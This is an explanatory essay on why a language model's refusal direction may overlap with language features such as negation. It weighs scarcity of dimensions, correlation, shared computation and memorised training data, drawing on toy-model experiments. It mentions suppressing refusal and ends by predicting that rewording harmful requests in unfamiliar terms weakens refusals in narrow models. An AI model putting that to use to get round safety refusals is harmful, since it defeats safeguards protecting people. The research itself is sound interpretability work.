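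Refusal depends on understanding negation more than the reverse. Damaging negation should therefore change refusals, but suppressing refusal should leave negation intact, because understanding "avoid" doesn't require a refusal feature. If the two features merely share a direction, disturbing either one should disturb the other, although unequal weights can make one effect larger. Models keep their general knowledge when researchers suppress refusal, which fits a one-way dependence. A full test would also damage negation and count the refusals.

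Shared computation does not necessarily make directions overlap inside the model, but they can appear to overlap when the refusal direction is estimated as the difference between average activations on harmful and harmless prompts. Suppose the true refusal direction r is perpendicular to a direction g for "asks for instructions", and both have length 1. If every harmful prompt asks for instructions but only half of the harmless ones do, the difference is r + 0.5g. Scaled to length 1, this difference has an inner product of 0.45 with g, whatever the model's width. Using harmless prompts that ask for instructions as often as the harmful ones do would remove this overlap.

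A task can also shape a model's directions without any correlation in the data. Prieto and colleagues trained a network to predict the compass direction from one American city to another, using each pair of cities only once. The network learned directions for the cities' coordinates, because subtracting coordinates solves the task. Its accuracy fell from 98% to 93% when they kept only the coordinate directions, and to 22% when they removed those directions. Refusal might depend on negation in a similar way, though this experiment didn't involve language.

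Words with more than one meaning can make the connection between safety and language look stronger than it is. A neuron that responds to "kill" in both "kill the process" and "kill a person" may seem to represent both programming and violence, when it only detects the word. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) corrected for such neurons in GPT-2, reclassifying 6.5% of the neurons flagged as polysemantic in one layer and an average of 10.4% across layers.

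Shared computation could even make the connection weaker in small models. A small model that refuses any prompt containing "bomb" uses very little grammar, whereas a larger model that distinguishes the three questions about chlorine gas depends on grammar much more.

### Small or repetitive training data

A network trained on few examples may memorise them instead of learning general features. In *Superposition, Memorization, and Double Descent*, Henighan, Carter and colleagues (2023) trained the earlier toy model on datasets of different sizes. They used 10,000 features, each active in one example in a thousand, so each example contained about ten. Most of their networks had two dimensions so that they could plot the results.

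When the network was trained on few examples, its feature directions looked disorderly, but the activation vectors of the examples formed a regular polygon. The network was storing T training examples in two dimensions, with 2/T of a dimension for each. When trained on many examples, it represented five general features out of 10,000 as a pentagon and largely did not represent the rest. At intermediate training set sizes, the error on new inputs rose before it fell as data was added, a pattern known as double descent.

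In comments published with the paper, Adam Jermyn reported that general features appeared once each feature had occurred about ten times in the data. Changing the weight decay did not affect this threshold. He also repeated some examples within a dataset of 30,000. An example that appeared five times displaced one of the five general features, and when the dataset contained more than five repeated examples, they displaced all five features.

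Memorisation could tie refusal to language because an example's activation vector is the sum of all its active features. If a model memorises one request for steps to commit fraud, the direction that triggers its refusal will include features for the request's wording and syntax. Extra width may not separate refusal from language, because a wider network trained on the same data can memorise more examples. Henighan and colleagues found that a larger network did worse on new inputs at some combinations of width and dataset size.

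Jermyn's threshold of ten occurrences may not apply to safety training. If it did, a kind of request that makes up 1% of a set of 1,000 examples would just reach it, and one with three examples would fall short. But the toy networks learned everything from scratch, while a language model already has features for fraud and negation before safety training begins. It may only have to connect them to refusal, which could take far fewer examples. The toy networks also went through their data 50,000 times, whereas fine-tuning usually makes a few passes. Jermyn also found that the threshold was less consistent in networks with more dimensions.

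Henighan and colleagues leave open whether their account of memorisation applies to real models. The evidence beyond the toy model is slight. In a small network for recognising handwritten digits, Chris Olah found a few odd training images that each had almost 100 times as much of a dimension to itself as a typical image. In chat models, a single direction can control refusals of many kinds of request, which would be surprising if safety training only produced a list of memorised prompts. Narrow safety data may still tie refusals to particular phrases. Researchers could check this by rewording the training prompts and seeing whether the model still refuses them.

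### How to tell scarcity from the other causes

The last column of the table assumes that researchers widen a model and train it again on the same data.

| Cause | Does overlap fall as width grows? | Is it above chance? | Does it survive added width? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scarcity | Yes, if the number of active features grows more slowly than width | Possibly, but mainly with other rare features | No, apart from chance overlap |
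| Correlation | Yes, but at different widths for different features | Yes, for features that occur together | Partly, especially with weight decay |
| Accident | Yes, the number of sharing pairs falls as 1/m | Only for a few pairs, which vary between training runs | Rarely |
| Shared computation | Not necessarily | Yes, if the measured direction includes language features | Yes |
| Little or repeated data | Not necessarily, and it may rise | Yes, for wording common in the examples | Yes, until the data become more varied |

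Comparing models that differ only in width, as proposed earlier, would help most in separating scarcity from other causes. If refusal and negation had an overlap of 0.1 at both 768 and 8,192 dimensions, multiplying by the square root of the width, √m, would give 2.8 and 9.1. A constant overlap would suggest that shared computation or the training data caused it. If the scaled value fell towards 1 as width increased, scarcity would be a better explanation, but correlation could produce the same result.

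Researchers could keep the model's width fixed and add harmless prompts with the same grammar as the harmful ones, so that grammar no longer predicts harm. Overlap due to correlation should then shrink, while overlap due only to lack of room should remain. The sign of the overlap is another clue to its cause, since correlated features tend to point the same way and features that rarely occur together tend to point in opposite directions. Repeating the training from different random starts would reveal accidental overlaps.

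A defender of the capacity argument can reply that correlation determines which features benefit from overlapping, but how much they overlap depends on how little room the model has. This fits what Elhage and colleagues observed, since correlated features overlapped only when there was no room to keep them perpendicular.

Prieto and colleagues trained a network on 12 artificial features with the same circular pattern of correlations as the months. Below six dimensions, the features formed a circle. From six to ten they formed opposite pairs, and at 12 they were perpendicular. In the network trained on real text, the months became nearly perpendicular at a width where the Roman numerals still overlapped in order, so the width at which a shortage of dimensions ends depends on the features.

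This is a good reply, and it means a narrow model could have more overlap with useful language features even if correlation is the immediate cause. But weight decay can preserve the same overlap in a wider model, so width alone doesn't determine how much overlap a model has. The reply also does little to explain overlap that comes from shared computation or repeated examples.

On this account, a narrow model would tie refusal mainly to the subjects and phrases that usually accompany harmful requests, and less to grammar in general. The model might then struggle to recognise a dangerous request without its usual context. If this account is right, rewording harmful requests in unfamiliar terms should reduce refusals more in narrow models than in wide ones trained on the same data.
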